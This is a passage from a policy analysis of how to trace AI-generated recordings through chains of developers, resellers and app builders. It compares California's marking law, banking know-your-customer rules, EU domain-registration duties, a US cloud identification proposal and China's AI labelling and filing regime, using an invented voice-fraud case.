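A legal duty could make such checks uniform and stop developers from dropping them when a competitor does. California's Act may instead restrict them. Since 30 September, a covered provider may not make access to its system depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". The Act makes developers responsible for marking outputs, which doesn't require anyone's name. Read literally, the clause would stop a developer from demanding an ID card, and perhaps even an email address. OpenAI could answer that it verifies organisations, while the clause protects individual users. The Act does not define "user", and the clause is too new for its limits to be clear.

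### The developer that never meets the end user

The most obvious objection to this view is that, in a resale chain, the developer does not know who asked for the output.

This objection does not matter for marking, or for attribution, which requires only the account that sent the request, and the developer already has that. It does apply to user identification, where defenders of the view usually rely on contracts. The developer could sell access only to companies that send a code for each end user and keep a record of the person behind it, and could suspend those that refuse. In doing so it would use the gatekeeper's power to withhold cooperation. The first version of California's Act took a similar approach, using licence terms to pass the marking function on to licensees.

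Contracts work well between a developer and its reseller, but less well further down the chain. A developer can check whether a reseller's requests contain codes, but not whether a code belongs to a real person or the reseller made it up. Its only direct sanction is against the reseller, whose honest customers would lose access too. A developer also earns money from every application that stays connected, so it has a reason not to look too closely. California's decision to drop compulsory revocation worsens this problem, since the provider can now send a notice and leave the licence in place.

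### Weights that anyone can download

Open-weight models raise a harder problem, because once a developer has published the weights, people run copies on their own computers and the developer receives no requests to mark or log. Anyone who has the weights can also change them. The Build argues that no embedded disclosure can be "extraordinarily difficult to remove" under these conditions, because a user can take out the watermarking step in an afternoon or train the model until the mark disappears. In its view, the Californian text can be read in only two ways: either the words "technically feasible" excuse open-weight developers from the duty, or publishing weights in the state is illegal.

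GitHub (2026), the software hosting service, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking California to drop compulsory licence revocation, because open source licences are meant to be permanent and irrevocable. They proposed the European approach, under which developers of open models only have to mention the rule on marks in their documentation. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that GitHub had misrepresented how free software licences work and that the AI systems in question were not free software. SB 1000 then resolved the practical problem by letting developers that cannot revoke a licence send a notice instead.

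California also places a duty on websites that distribute models. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers weights for download must not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required disclosures. The Build predicts that cautious sites will use blanket filters or block Californian visitors rather than assess each model. A mark trained into the weights would still have some value, because many users, perhaps including a careless fraudster, won't bother to remove it.

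Supporters can fairly say that no rule helps when someone runs a model at home, because no builder or reseller is involved. But many open-weight models reach the public through companies that host them and sell access. Such a company processes every request, as a developer does for its own hosted model, and could take over the duty. The EU already holds the builder responsible whatever model it uses. A rule that bound only the original developer would not cover these hosting services, so it needs to make a second company responsible in such cases.

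### The director's voice with a duty on the developer

In the invented case, if California's marking rules apply and the developer hosts the voice model itself, the developer adds a watermark to the recording when the model generates it. The watermark contains the developer's name, the version, the time and a unique identifier. If it survives the dubbing tool's compression and the phone call, the defrauded company can read these details with the developer's free tool. The company may have to try several developers' tools, but far fewer than if each application had its own.

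The developer can then look up the identifier, if it kept a record of which account received it. If it deleted that record with its other logs, it can confirm only that its model made the recording, and when. The Act would not have required it to identify the account, although keeping the records would be cheap. A line containing an identifier, an account number and a time takes less than 100 bytes, so the records for a billion recordings would fit in 100 gigabytes. They would contain none of the customers' words or voices.

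The lookup leads to the reseller's account, and the exact time in the watermark should help the reseller identify the dubbing tool. If the reseller has shut down, the developer's own identity check may at least provide the name of someone who worked there.

The developer might also have prevented the fraud, which a hidden mark on the finished recording could not do. The developer processed the director's voice sample and the sentence ordering an urgent transfer, and it could have refused the request or asked for proof that the director had agreed. A film studio dubbing a thriller might send the same sentence, so refusing every such request would block legitimate work. If the developer suspended the reseller's account instead, it would also cut off 299 other applications and nearly 2 million people who had nothing to do with the fraud.

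## The view that every company should identify its own direct customer

In the invented case, the developer can trace the recording to a reseller's account, but it has no dealings with the 300 applications behind that account or their 2 million users. Banks have long faced the same limit, and under a rule modelled on theirs, each company would identify only the customers who hold accounts with it. The developer would identify the reseller, the reseller would identify whoever runs each application, and the company running the dubbing tool would identify its 40,000 users. If the police sent lawful requests, the developer would name the reseller, the reseller would name the dubbing company, and the dubbing company would name the user.

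No company would have to know everyone in the chain. The developer would check 10,000 account holders instead of 2 million people it has no direct dealings with, and it would do so when they open their accounts and are already giving their details. A user of the dubbing tool would show an ID card to one company rather than three. The reseller could also keep its customer list from the developer, which sells access directly too and might want to win those customers.

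This rule is modeled on the law against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard in a list of recommendations that countries turn into national law. FATF adopted the current list in February 2012 and last updated it in June 2026 (FATF 2012). The recommendations relevant to an AI supply chain cover a bank's own customers (Recommendation 10), services for other banks (13), the information sent with a payment (16) and reliance on another company's checks (17).

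### How a bank identifies its customer

Recommendation 10 requires banks to do customer due diligence. A bank must verify who the customer is and, if the customer is a company, identify the people who own or control it. It must also ask what the account is for and keep checking that the customer's payments fit that purpose.

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, gives the American rule in detail. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain a person's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number. Within a reasonable time afterwards, it must verify the customer's identity from documents or by other means, for example by comparing the details with a credit agency's records. The bank has to reach a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the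 customer. It must also decide in advance when it will refuse an account, restrict it or close it because the checks have failed.

A company can reasonably believe it knows who a customer is and still be wrong. When the rule was issued in 2003, the U.S. Treasury explained that a bank need not confirm every detail or find out whether a passport was validly issued, unless the document shows obvious signs of fraud. A bank that accepts a good forgery has therefore complied, and an application builder under the same standard could also comply while holding a false name.

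Banks must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. Recommendation 11 separately requires them to keep transaction records for at least five years, and an AI rule would need to require both kinds of record. Without a record of who made which recording, the dubbing tool's provider could not trace a recording to one of its 40,000 verified customers. AI companies often delete such records within weeks.

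Searching for a company's owners helps when a fraudster hides behind the company, but not when he pays the account holder to make the recording, as Steve Kramer did in the New Hampshire case.

### When one bank serves another bank's customers

Suppose a customer of a small Kenyan bank wants to pay a supplier in US dollars. The bank has no American branch, so it holds an account with a large New York bank, which processes the payment. In this arrangement, called correspondent banking, the New York bank is the "correspondent" and the Kenyan bank is the "respondent". The correspondent moves money for people it has never met, much as a developer generates recordings for strangers.

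For years, correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other ("respondent") banks, were unsure whether they had to identify the respondents' customers. According to BIS, which serves the world's central banks, this uncertainty was among the main reasons they gave for cutting back such accounts. FATF's non-binding *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) clarified that there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" that the correspondent carry out due diligence on the respondent's customers.

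The correspondent must instead examine the respondent closely, and Recommendation 13 adds to its ordinary duties when the service crosses a border. The correspondent first verifies the respondent and its owners. It must confirm that the respondent is not a shell bank, which has no physical presence in the country that licensed it and belongs to no supervised group. It then finds out what kinds of customers the respondent serves, in which countries, and how much money the respondent expects to send. It also checks the respondent's reputation and the quality of its supervision, including any past money laundering investigation.

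The correspondent next looks at the respondent's own system for checking customers. It should confirm that someone independent audits the system and, for a riskier respondent, may read the audit, interview the compliance staff or visit. Senior management must approve the relationship before it begins. The correspondent then monitors the payments and reviews the relationship periodically.

If a payment looks odd, the correspondent asks the respondent about it, usually after it has gone through. It may ask how long the respondent has known the customer, where the money came from and why the customer sent it. If the respondent doesn't answer promptly, the correspondent may report the payment as suspicious and reassess the whole relationship. The view depends on this mechanism. Each company keeps its customers' names to itself until someone asks about a particular transaction, and a company that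 can't answer risks losing its access.

FATF also covers longer chains, in which a respondent serves other banks that reach the correspondent through it. This is called nesting. The respondent must disclose it, and the correspondent must know where the nested banks do business and have ways to detect undisclosed ones. The AI equivalent is a gateway that supplies another gateway. The developer sees one API key whether or not its reseller supplies other resellers, but it could require the reseller to declare them. It could also look for signs of undisclosed ones, such as a customer with ten employees that sends requests around the clock in 40 languages.

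Two more details in the guidance would suit AI companies. FATF suggests that a bank have a money-transfer firm open separate accounts for its own business and its customers' payments. A reseller that also runs its own chatbot could likewise use separate keys, so that the developer knows which requests come from the reseller's customers. FATF also says that a correspondent bank should consider milder steps before ending a relationship, such as refusing one payment, limiting certain services or giving notice. A developer that suspects one of a reseller's customers of voice fraud could switch off only voice cloning for that reseller. The honest dubbing tools would still lose their main feature, but the reseller's other applications would be unaffected.

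### Relying on another company's check

A correspondent bank has no duty to identify the respondent bank's customers, so it isn't delegating that task to the respondent. Reliance, by contrast, applies when two companies share a customer and the second wants to use the identity check the first has already done. In AI, this would happen when a builder that has verified its identity with OpenAI opens an account with a gateway.

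Recommendation 17 lets an institution rely on another's checks, but the relying institution remains responsible if they are faulty. In the guidance, FATF applies this rule to a bank that uses another bank's information about a shared respondent. The relying bank must be able to get a copy of the information without delay and must be satisfied that the other bank is regulated and has reliable measures.

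The American rule, 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6), is more generous. As well as sharing the customer, the two institutions must meet three conditions:

- The reliance is reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution has to run an anti-money-laundering programme and has a federal financial regulator.
- The other institution signs a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has implemented its programme and will carry out the specified checks.

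The U.S. Treasury explained that a bank that meets all three conditions is not responsible if the other institution does the work badly. If it misses any one of them, it remains solely responsible. A bank is also fully responsible when it uses an agent, such as a car dealer who checks a buyer's identity for the bank making the loan.

AI companies could not use the generous version as it stands, because no federal financial regulator supervises OpenAI or a gateway. Reliance between them would work more like the car dealer's case, in which a company that relies on another's identity check is still responsible if the check is faulty. This also seems the better rule for a new industry, because a gateway that could pass on the blame along with the work would have every reason to accept the cheapest check available.

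### The information that travels with a payment

If each company identifies only its own direct customer, an investigator needs every company in the chain to answer. Banks reduce this dependence by sending some information along with the money. Under Recommendation 16, often called the "travel rule", the sender's bank puts the sender's details into the payment message, and the banks in between pass them on.

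FATF (2025) revised the rule in June 2025. The revision defines the payment chain as starting with the institution that receives the customer's instruction, and clarifies who must include the information and who must make sure that it stays unchanged. For cross-border payments above 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals, the message must contain a name, address and date of birth. Institutions must also use tools that protect against fraud and error, such as checks that the recipient's bank details are right. The changes will take effect by the end of 2030, and in June 2026 FATF (2026) opened a consultation on guidance for them.

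National thresholds differ. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the United States requires both banks and non-bank firms to pass on the information for payments of $3,000 or more. The firm considers the most notable part of the revision to be the new duties to obtain and send information about the recipient.

The closest equivalent in AI is the code for each end user that OpenAI and Anthropic accept. It discloses less, since a bank receives a name and a developer would receive only a string of characters. The string is enough for tracing if the application builder can match it to an account. Following Recommendation 16, the law could make the code compulsory and forbid intermediaries from breaking the link between the code and the account. OpenRouter, which sends a hashed identity in place of the builder's code, would then have to forward the original code or keep a record linking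 the two.

Payments are only partly comparable to recordings. The recipient's bank receives the sender's details with the money, so a defrauded company can ask its own bank who sent a payment. The accounts clerk in the invented case receives only a voice. The code identifying the end user went up the chain to the developer, and the recording carries nothing that identifies its source unless somebody marked it. Even if every company identifies its own customer, the victim still needs a mark that leads to the start of the chain.

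The other difference concerns thresholds. A larger payment usually means a larger risk, so a rule that starts at $1,000 exempts small senders without much loss. But the price of an AI output indicates very little about the harm it can do, as the New Hampshire robocall showed. A threshold could instead depend on the kind of request, with checks for cloning a real person's voice but not for translating a menu, though someone would have to draw up and maintain the list of requests that need checks.

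### Domain names

The trade in domain names resembles the AI supply chain more closely than banking does. A registry runs an ending such as .eu, and registrars sell names under it to the public. Many registrars also work through resellers, such as web designers who register a name for a client when they build the site. A proxy service may put its own details in the registration record instead of the client's, so an investigator finds the service first.

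Anyone could once use a public directory called WHOIS to look up who held a domain name. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, much of the personal data disappeared from the directory, and police forces and owners of well-known brands lobbied governments to get it back. According to the DNS Research Federation's account of the dispute, the EU responded with Article 28 of its cybersecurity directive, NIS2. The article requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete registration data in their own databases and to give access to specific data on a lawful and properly justified request, but it does not restore the public directory.

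The duty does apply to resellers. The directive's definition, which ERA's *Entity providing domain name registration services* reproduces, covers "a registrar or an agent acting on behalf of registrars" and gives resellers and privacy or proxy services as examples. Article 2(4) applies the directive to these businesses regardless of their size (EUR-Lex, 2022), so even a web designer who resells domain names from home can fall under it.

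*Article 28, Database of domain name registration data* requires companies to reply to a request for access within 72 hours. The rules must not lead several companies to collect the same data, so registries, registrars and resellers have to cooperate. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state puts it into its own law. CircleID's *Article 28 of the NIS2 Directive and the DNS Industry* (2023) reported that the industry was still debating which companies Article 28 covers and what it requires of those outside the EU.

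If AI companies had the same deadline, three of them replying in turn would take at most nine days. If every layer kept logs for 30 days, the victim would have about three weeks to discover the fraud and find the developer. However, a company could meet the deadline by refusing the request.

An investigator of a fraudulent website also has an advantage over a defrauded AI company. The domain name is visible in the address bar and leads directly to a registration that somebody has to renew. A request to an AI model is over in seconds and leaves no visible name on the output. Registration data alone can be enough to identify who holds a web address, while an AI company also needs a log to trace a request.

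### The American proposal for cloud computing

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed extending customer identification to cloud computing in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The proposal follows a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who use American infrastructure. It covers "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose.

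*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), in AGORA's public collection of AI laws and policies, would require every American provider to have a written programme for verifying foreign customers before they open an account (section 7.302). The provider would collect each customer's name, address, email, telephone number and means of payment, and record the network addresses from which they manage the account. Company customers would have to name anyone who owns at least 25% or exercises substantial control. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Americans would be exempt, but only after the provider had taken reasonable care to establish that they were American. A free trial would count as an account.

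Under Section 7.303, an American provider would leave a foreign reseller to identify its own customers, but would have to ensure that the reseller runs a programme of the same standard and give the Department a copy within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that the reseller was failing to do this, the provider would have to take steps to close the account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Section 7.304 would also require a yearly certification that includes a list of all foreign resellers and the number of foreign customers whose identity the provider had not verified.

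An American reseller would not be supervised in this way, because the proposal treats it as a provider with its own duties, although it could adopt its supplier's programme. The Department would thus directly regulate the companies that American law can reach and use them to control those it can't. An AI rule could do the same when a developer is in California and its reseller is in a country that will not cooperate, because the reseller's government would not have to do anything. But the developer would be judging a foreign company's paperwork from a distance, with a commercial interest in finding it adequate.

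Section 7.306 would let the Department waive identity checks for a provider or foreign reseller that runs a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. An AI developer could argue for a similar exemption if its monitoring caught voice fraud more reliably than an ID check would deter it.

The proposal probably doesn't cover selling access to a model, because a customer who sends sentences to a speech API doesn't choose what software runs on the developer's machines. It would cover foreign users who rent a server to run a downloaded open-weight voice model, even though the model's developer can never see them.

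Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). The copy that AGORA collected in March 2025 was still marked as proposed and not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI, one of the two executive orders the proposal was meant to carry out. The other, from the last days of Trump's first term, first called for customer checks.

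### The banking rules applied to an AI supply chain

| Banking rule | Developer | Reseller | Application builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer (Recommendation 10) | Verifies resellers and other direct customers | Verifies each builder | Verifies each end user |
| Examine a customer that serves others (Recommendation 13) | Reviews the reseller's checks without identifying its builders | Reviews the builder's checks without identifying its end users | Nothing, unless a user resells the product |
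| Disclose nested relationships | Asks whether the reseller supplies other resellers | Declares any that it supplies | Declares any company that sells its product on |
| Answer a question about one transaction | Finds the request and asks the reseller | Names the builder | Names the end user |
| Rely on another company's check (Recommendation 17) | May accept a cloud host's check of a shared customer, but answers for it | May accept the developer's check of a builder, but answers for it | May accept a bank's check of an end user, but answers for it |
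| Send information with the transaction (Recommendation 16) | Stores the code with its record of the request | Forwards the code unchanged | Attaches a code for each end user |

When AWS hosts the model and the developer sees no requests, AWS would have to do the reseller's work and also the developer's work listed in the rows on questions and codes.

The developer's column is closest to present practice, since large developers already tie requests to accounts and verify some organisations. The duties in the first row are heaviest for the application builder, because many builders know their users only by an email address. A bank of any size employs people to check identities, but the dubbing tool may be run by two programmers who would need to buy the service. That cost falls hardest on the smallest companies.

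### Regulators license banks but not AI resellers

FATF can tell a New York bank not to investigate a Kenyan bank's customers because a Kenyan supervisor is supposed to check that the Kenyan bank does so itself. Supervision appears in every rule that lets one bank trust another. The correspondent (here, the New York bank) must consider how well the authorities supervise the respondent (the Kenyan bank), and it can't deal with shell banks. Under both the FATF and American rules on reliance, a bank can rely only on a regulated partner. The FATF recommendations also require supervision of money-transfer firms, which are often small.

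Nobody licenses AI resellers as resellers. Anyone with a payment card and an API key can start reselling access in an afternoon, and can start again under another name if a developer closes the account. Almost none of the unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues examined had a valid company registration. With no supervisor, only a contractual promise commits a reseller to checking its customers. If it breaks that promise, it loses one supplier, whereas a bank that did the same could lose its licence and its whole business.

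Supporters can reasonably reply that EU law puts the duty directly on domain-name resellers without requiring them to get a licence first. They can also point to the American cloud proposal, which would make the supplier answer for a reseller that the authorities can't reach. Both replies work best for resellers that the developer knows about. They do much less about a person who opens an ordinary account, doesn't disclose the resale and passes on strangers' requests. Banks have the same trouble with undisclosed nesting, but a supervisor has already examined the bank's account holder.

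Customers also have less reason to be honest about who they are. Someone who opens a bank account under a false name risks losing the money in it, but a user who wants one recording has nothing in the account to lose and may never come back. If the dubbing tool asks for a passport, that user can go to a competitor that doesn't, so the rule would have to apply to the whole market, including services abroad.

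The new California clause that may stop developers from demanding an ID card could also bind application builders, since they can be covered providers too. Until the courts clarify the clause or legislators make an exception, a builder that followed the banking model there might break the law by checking its users' identities.

### The director's voice when every company knows its customer

In the invented case, a mark in the recording leads the defrauded company to the developer, and the police send a request. The developer finds the reseller's account and can supply a verified company name, its owners and the developer's review of how the reseller checks its customers. The reseller matches the request to the dubbing tool and names the tool's two owners. Those owners find the account that made the recording, with a name, address and date of birth. If each company answers within 72 hours,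 the police have a name within nine days of their first request.

The police may still need a legal order for each company, unless the contracts oblige each one to answer. Correspondent banks often agree in writing, in advance, on the conditions for requests for information. A developer could include the same term in its contract with the reseller, and the reseller could include it in its contracts with builders. The information could then pass back up the chain to the developer, which would learn the user's name. The contracts could instead require each company to answer the police directly, so that the developer does not learn the name.

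The name may belong to a victim of identity theft or to someone hired for the job, like Carpenter. In either case the police would have an account, a means of payment and a person to question, which is more than they would get from a free email address. To make this possible, the dubbing tool would also have identified 39,999 other users who had done nothing wrong.

The trace is less reliable if the reseller is unofficial. Suppose someone opened an account with the developer under their real name and resold access without telling the developer. The developer would have identified its direct customer, as the rule requires, but police who visited that person might find no record that the dubbing tool's maker was ever a customer.

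## The view that every layer should be registered and every user named

AI resellers in Europe and the United States have no supervisor like the ones that check banks, and China has gone furthest towards creating one. Chinese law places duties on model suppliers, the services built on their models, the app stores and platforms that distribute those services, and users. It requires many of the services to register with the government and check who their users are. Every synthetic recording or image in circulation should then have a responsible party on record.

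Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, explained the reasoning in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Yu writes that the system should make it possible to tell which content a machine generated, who generated it and where it came from. Several parties handle content before it reaches the public, so each has a defined task. The service that generates a file labels it, and the platform carrying the file checks the label and adds to it. App stores check that the service can label its outputs, and people who post AI content must declare it.

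The same records also serve political control. The rules require AI services to keep to the "correct political direction" and forbid content that harms the image of the nation. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes a case from March 2025, in which a user surnamed Xu used an app's AI writing feature to invent a story about a celebrity gambling away a fortune in Macau. Police announced their findings four days later, and Xu was detained for eight days. The system led police to Xu quickly, though possibly through the platforms that carried the story rather than the app that generated it.

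### The duties at each layer

The two main sets of rules are the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023, and the Labelling Measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) gives the first in English. "Deep synthesis" means using AI techniques to generate or edit text, speech, images, video or virtual scenes. The Labelling Measures specify how companies must label that content.

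| Layer in Chinese law | Closest equivalent in the supply chain | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical supporter | Developer whose model runs in another company's product | File its algorithm, assess the security of face and voice tools, cooperate with inspections |
| Service provider | Application builder, or developer with its own app | Verify users, label outputs, keep logs, file or register |
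| App store | None | Check filings and labelling materials before listing an app |
| Content platform | Platform | Look for the hidden label, add a visible notice, write its own name into the file |
| User | End user | Declare AI content when publishing it, leave labels in place |

The Provisions define a technical supporter only as someone who provides technical support for a deep synthesis service. A developer whose model runs inside somebody else's dubbing tool clearly fits this definition. A reseller probably does too, since it supplies access to the model, but neither set of rules mentions resale.

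Article 9 of the Provisions requires service providers to verify their users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. A phone number is enough because Chinese phone companies have to identify their own subscribers. This makes the check much cheaper than a bank's. The two programmers who run a dubbing tool can text each new user a code and leave the passport check to the phone company. A fraudster can get past the text-message check with a SIM card registered to someone else.

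The article also bans providers from offering publishing services to anyone who has not passed the check. It does not ban them from letting such a person make and download a file, although the general duty to verify users covers that person too.

Only the service provider has to verify users. A developer acting as technical supporter doesn't need to know who uses the dubbing tool, so each user shows their identity once, to the company closest to them, much as in the banking model. The main addition is a regulator with the power to request information. Article 21 requires both service providers and technical supporters to cooperate with inspections and supply technical help and data. The builder's confidentiality promises to its customers would do little to prevent this.

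Providers must also review what users type and what the model produces, and record and report illegal or "negative" information. A builder in China therefore keeps records for monitoring as well as tracing, and both help an investigator looking for a fraudster.

### Labels that people can see or hear

A service must add a perceptible label if its outputs might confuse or mislead the public. Article 17 of the Provisions lists the services covered, including voice imitation. The technical details are in GB 45438-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法*, 2025), a compulsory national standard that took effect on the same day as the Labelling Measures. The label on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, and the label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. A recording needs either a spoken notice or a rhythm of short,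 long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Files that users can download must contain the label.

The rule on voice imitation already existed in 2024, though without the technical standard, and it did not prevent a wave of fakes. Over the National Day holiday that year, videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the chief executive of Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs. Some had him complaining about traffic jams and others had him swearing.

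Article 9 of the Labelling Measures lets a user ask for output without the perceptible label. A film studio, for instance, would not want a Morse code label in its soundtrack. The service may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. The service must also keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the unlabelled output. A user who later publishes the content must declare it as AI-generated and label it.

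The six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 9 applies only to output without the visible label. Article 16 of the Provisions requires logs more generally but leaves the period to other laws. A user who gives up the visible label therefore leaves a longer record with the service, and six months would be enough for most frauds to come to light.

The exemption doesn't cover the hidden label, which must stay in the file whatever the user asks for. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) points this out in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), which reviews the first ten months of the Labelling Measures.

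### The hidden record in each file

The hidden label is a short record in the file's metadata under the name "AIGC", for AI-generated content. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the format, which has seven fields. The table shows their values for an invented video from the dubbing tool, first when the tool makes it and then after a video site publishes it. The example assumes that the dubbing tool counts as the producer.

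| Field | What it holds | When the tool makes the file | After the site publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly, 3 for suspected | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generating service | DUBTOOL | DUBTOOL |
| ProduceID | The service's unique number for this content | D-2026-000417 | D-2026-000417 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the producer | A digital signature | The same signature |
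| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that spread the content | DUBTOOL | VIDEOSITE |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this content | D-2026-000417 | V-88120563 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | Empty | Empty |

When the generating service writes the record, it enters itself as both producer and propagator. The platform then replaces the propagator's name and number with its own. If the file has no hidden label but the person posting it says it is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers the content may be synthetic. If there is no label or declaration but the platform finds signs of AI, it tells viewers the content is suspected to be synthetic. Values 2 and 3 record these two weaker findings.

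Each file may contain only one such record, so when the video moves to another site, that site's name replaces the first one. Yu defends this limit because a list of every company that had handled a file would cost platforms more to send, store and process. An investigator can therefore see where a file started and where it was last published, but nothing in between. The format doesn't record the company that trained the model or the reseller that sold access to it, unless one of them is the producer.

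The record doesn't contain the user's name either. The European Commission also wants companies to keep creators' details out of their marks. The difference is that in China the generating service should be able to link the content number to a verified user.

Metadata is easy to lose. The standard allows watermarks, which are harder to remove, but doesn't require them. The regulator cited technical difficulty and cost in its published answers to reporters, and Yu adds that many small websites could not have managed watermarks. The digital signature is also optional. Without one, a fraudster could enter a rival company's name in the record, and the only safeguard is a ban on forging labels.

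In March 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted rules for the codes that identify companies in the record (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*, 2025). Six more guidelines followed in August, covering metadata for different kinds of file, metadata protection and the detection of AI content (MLex, *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content*, 2025). Companies also have to submit information about their labels when they file with the regulator. Legal experts told state media that details such as watermark algorithms and company codes could help the police trace illegal content to a service or a user (Huanqiu, 2025).

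### Whose name goes into the record

If a dubbing tool uses another company's voice model, the rules do not make clear whether the ContentProducer is the builder of the tool or the developer of the model.

The service provider has the duty to label, which the Provisions describe as marking content made by the provider's own users. This suggests that the duty falls on the application builder, because they are the builder's users. But the standard defines a generating service as anyone who uses AI to offer generation to the public, "including through programmable interfaces". A developer that sells API access to anyone who signs up seems to fit that definition too. The standard allows one record per file and has no rule for when two companies qualify.

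One company can also hold both roles. OCPL gives the example of DeepSeek, which is a technical supporter when other companies build on its models and a service provider when it offers its own website and API.

Alibaba Cloud's own products differ in who fills in the record. Its speech service, described in Alibaba Cloud's *CosyVoice client events* (2026), adds the record only if the caller switches it on. The caller can then choose the propagator's name and number; otherwise the service enters an Alibaba Cloud account number and the request number. The documentation lists no setting for the producer, so Alibaba Cloud presumably fills in that field itself. With the video tool in Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, the customer supplies the whole record, including the producer's name.

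The choice of name in the record matters to an investigator in the same way as the choice of watermark does in the EU. An investigator can go straight from the builder's name to the company that verified the user, but has to go through the reseller if the record names the developer instead. A propagator field with the caller's account number, as in Alibaba Cloud's speech service, would save a step when the record names the developer, but only until a platform overwrites the field.

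### Filing the model and registering the application

Chinese companies can face three procedures with easily confused names. The oldest is the algorithm filing, in which a company reports what its algorithm does and how the company has assessed it. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, that both service providers and technical supporters must file if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Baidu has filed its Ernie model twice, once as a service provider for its app and website and once as a technical supporter for its business products, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

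The second procedure, the filing of generative AI services, is much harder. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that a company gives the authorities test accounts before launch and may have to retrain the model several times until they are satisfied. Scholars disagree on whether this amounts to a licence, though the distinction makes little difference to a company that can't launch without the filing. Angela Huyue Zhang has described it as registration, while Matt Sheehan thinks that regulators use it like a licence by withholding acceptance.

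The third procedure is for applications that call an already filed model through an API or in some other direct way. Such an application registers with the local office of the regulator instead of repeating the national filing. Once online, it must show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's information page. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices, repeats these rules. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the national filing and 224 applications registered locally.

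| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | Not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2024 figure comes from Bit Wise, and the next two rows come from China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while national filings grew by two thirds. This is consistent with most new products being applications built on existing models.

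The displayed filing number helps with tracing because an investigator who has identified the dubbing tool can see which developer's model it uses without asking the reseller. But the number is reliable only if the builder knows which model the reseller is supplying. If the reseller has secretly substituted a cheaper model, as some resellers may have done in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the builder will unknowingly display the wrong developer's number.

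Registration also guarantees less than a banking licence does. The lawyers and other insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that the pre-launch tests concentrate on the content a model produces, and none described an inspection of how a company verifies its users or stores its logs. The registers are also incomplete, because the duty covers only services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials seem to read that phrase broadly but without a clear limit, so it is uncertain whether a business that sells a tool only to other businesses has to file.

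### The first year of enforcement

According to the regulator's own figures, which Yu reported, Doubao, DeepSeek and other major services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months and given users more than a billion labelled files. Only a file can contain the hidden record, so the great majority of these outputs presumably had just a visible label. Platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million items. In a survey by the secretariat of the cybersecurity standards committee, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels a month after the rules took effect, and 60% thought the labels helped them. None of these figures measures how much AI content went unlabelled.

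OCPL's review of that question is less encouraging. Generating services do label their outputs, but some use the exemption in Article 9 to offer output without a visible label as a product feature. Dreamina, an image and video service owned by ByteDance, puts a visible watermark on free users' output but not on paying users' output. Dramart, another ByteDance service, explains the legal requirements to users who choose the unmarked version. Both practices can be lawful if the agreement and the logs are in order, but a fraudster may need only a subscription to avoid the visible label.

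The rules rely too heavily on the hidden label, because a screenshot, a change of format or a new export from editing software can delete the metadata. OCPL also found tools on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao that remove visible watermarks. Without labels, platforms have to rely on software that estimates whether content is AI-generated. Commercial detectors that recognised 91% of fully synthetic images recognised only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered.

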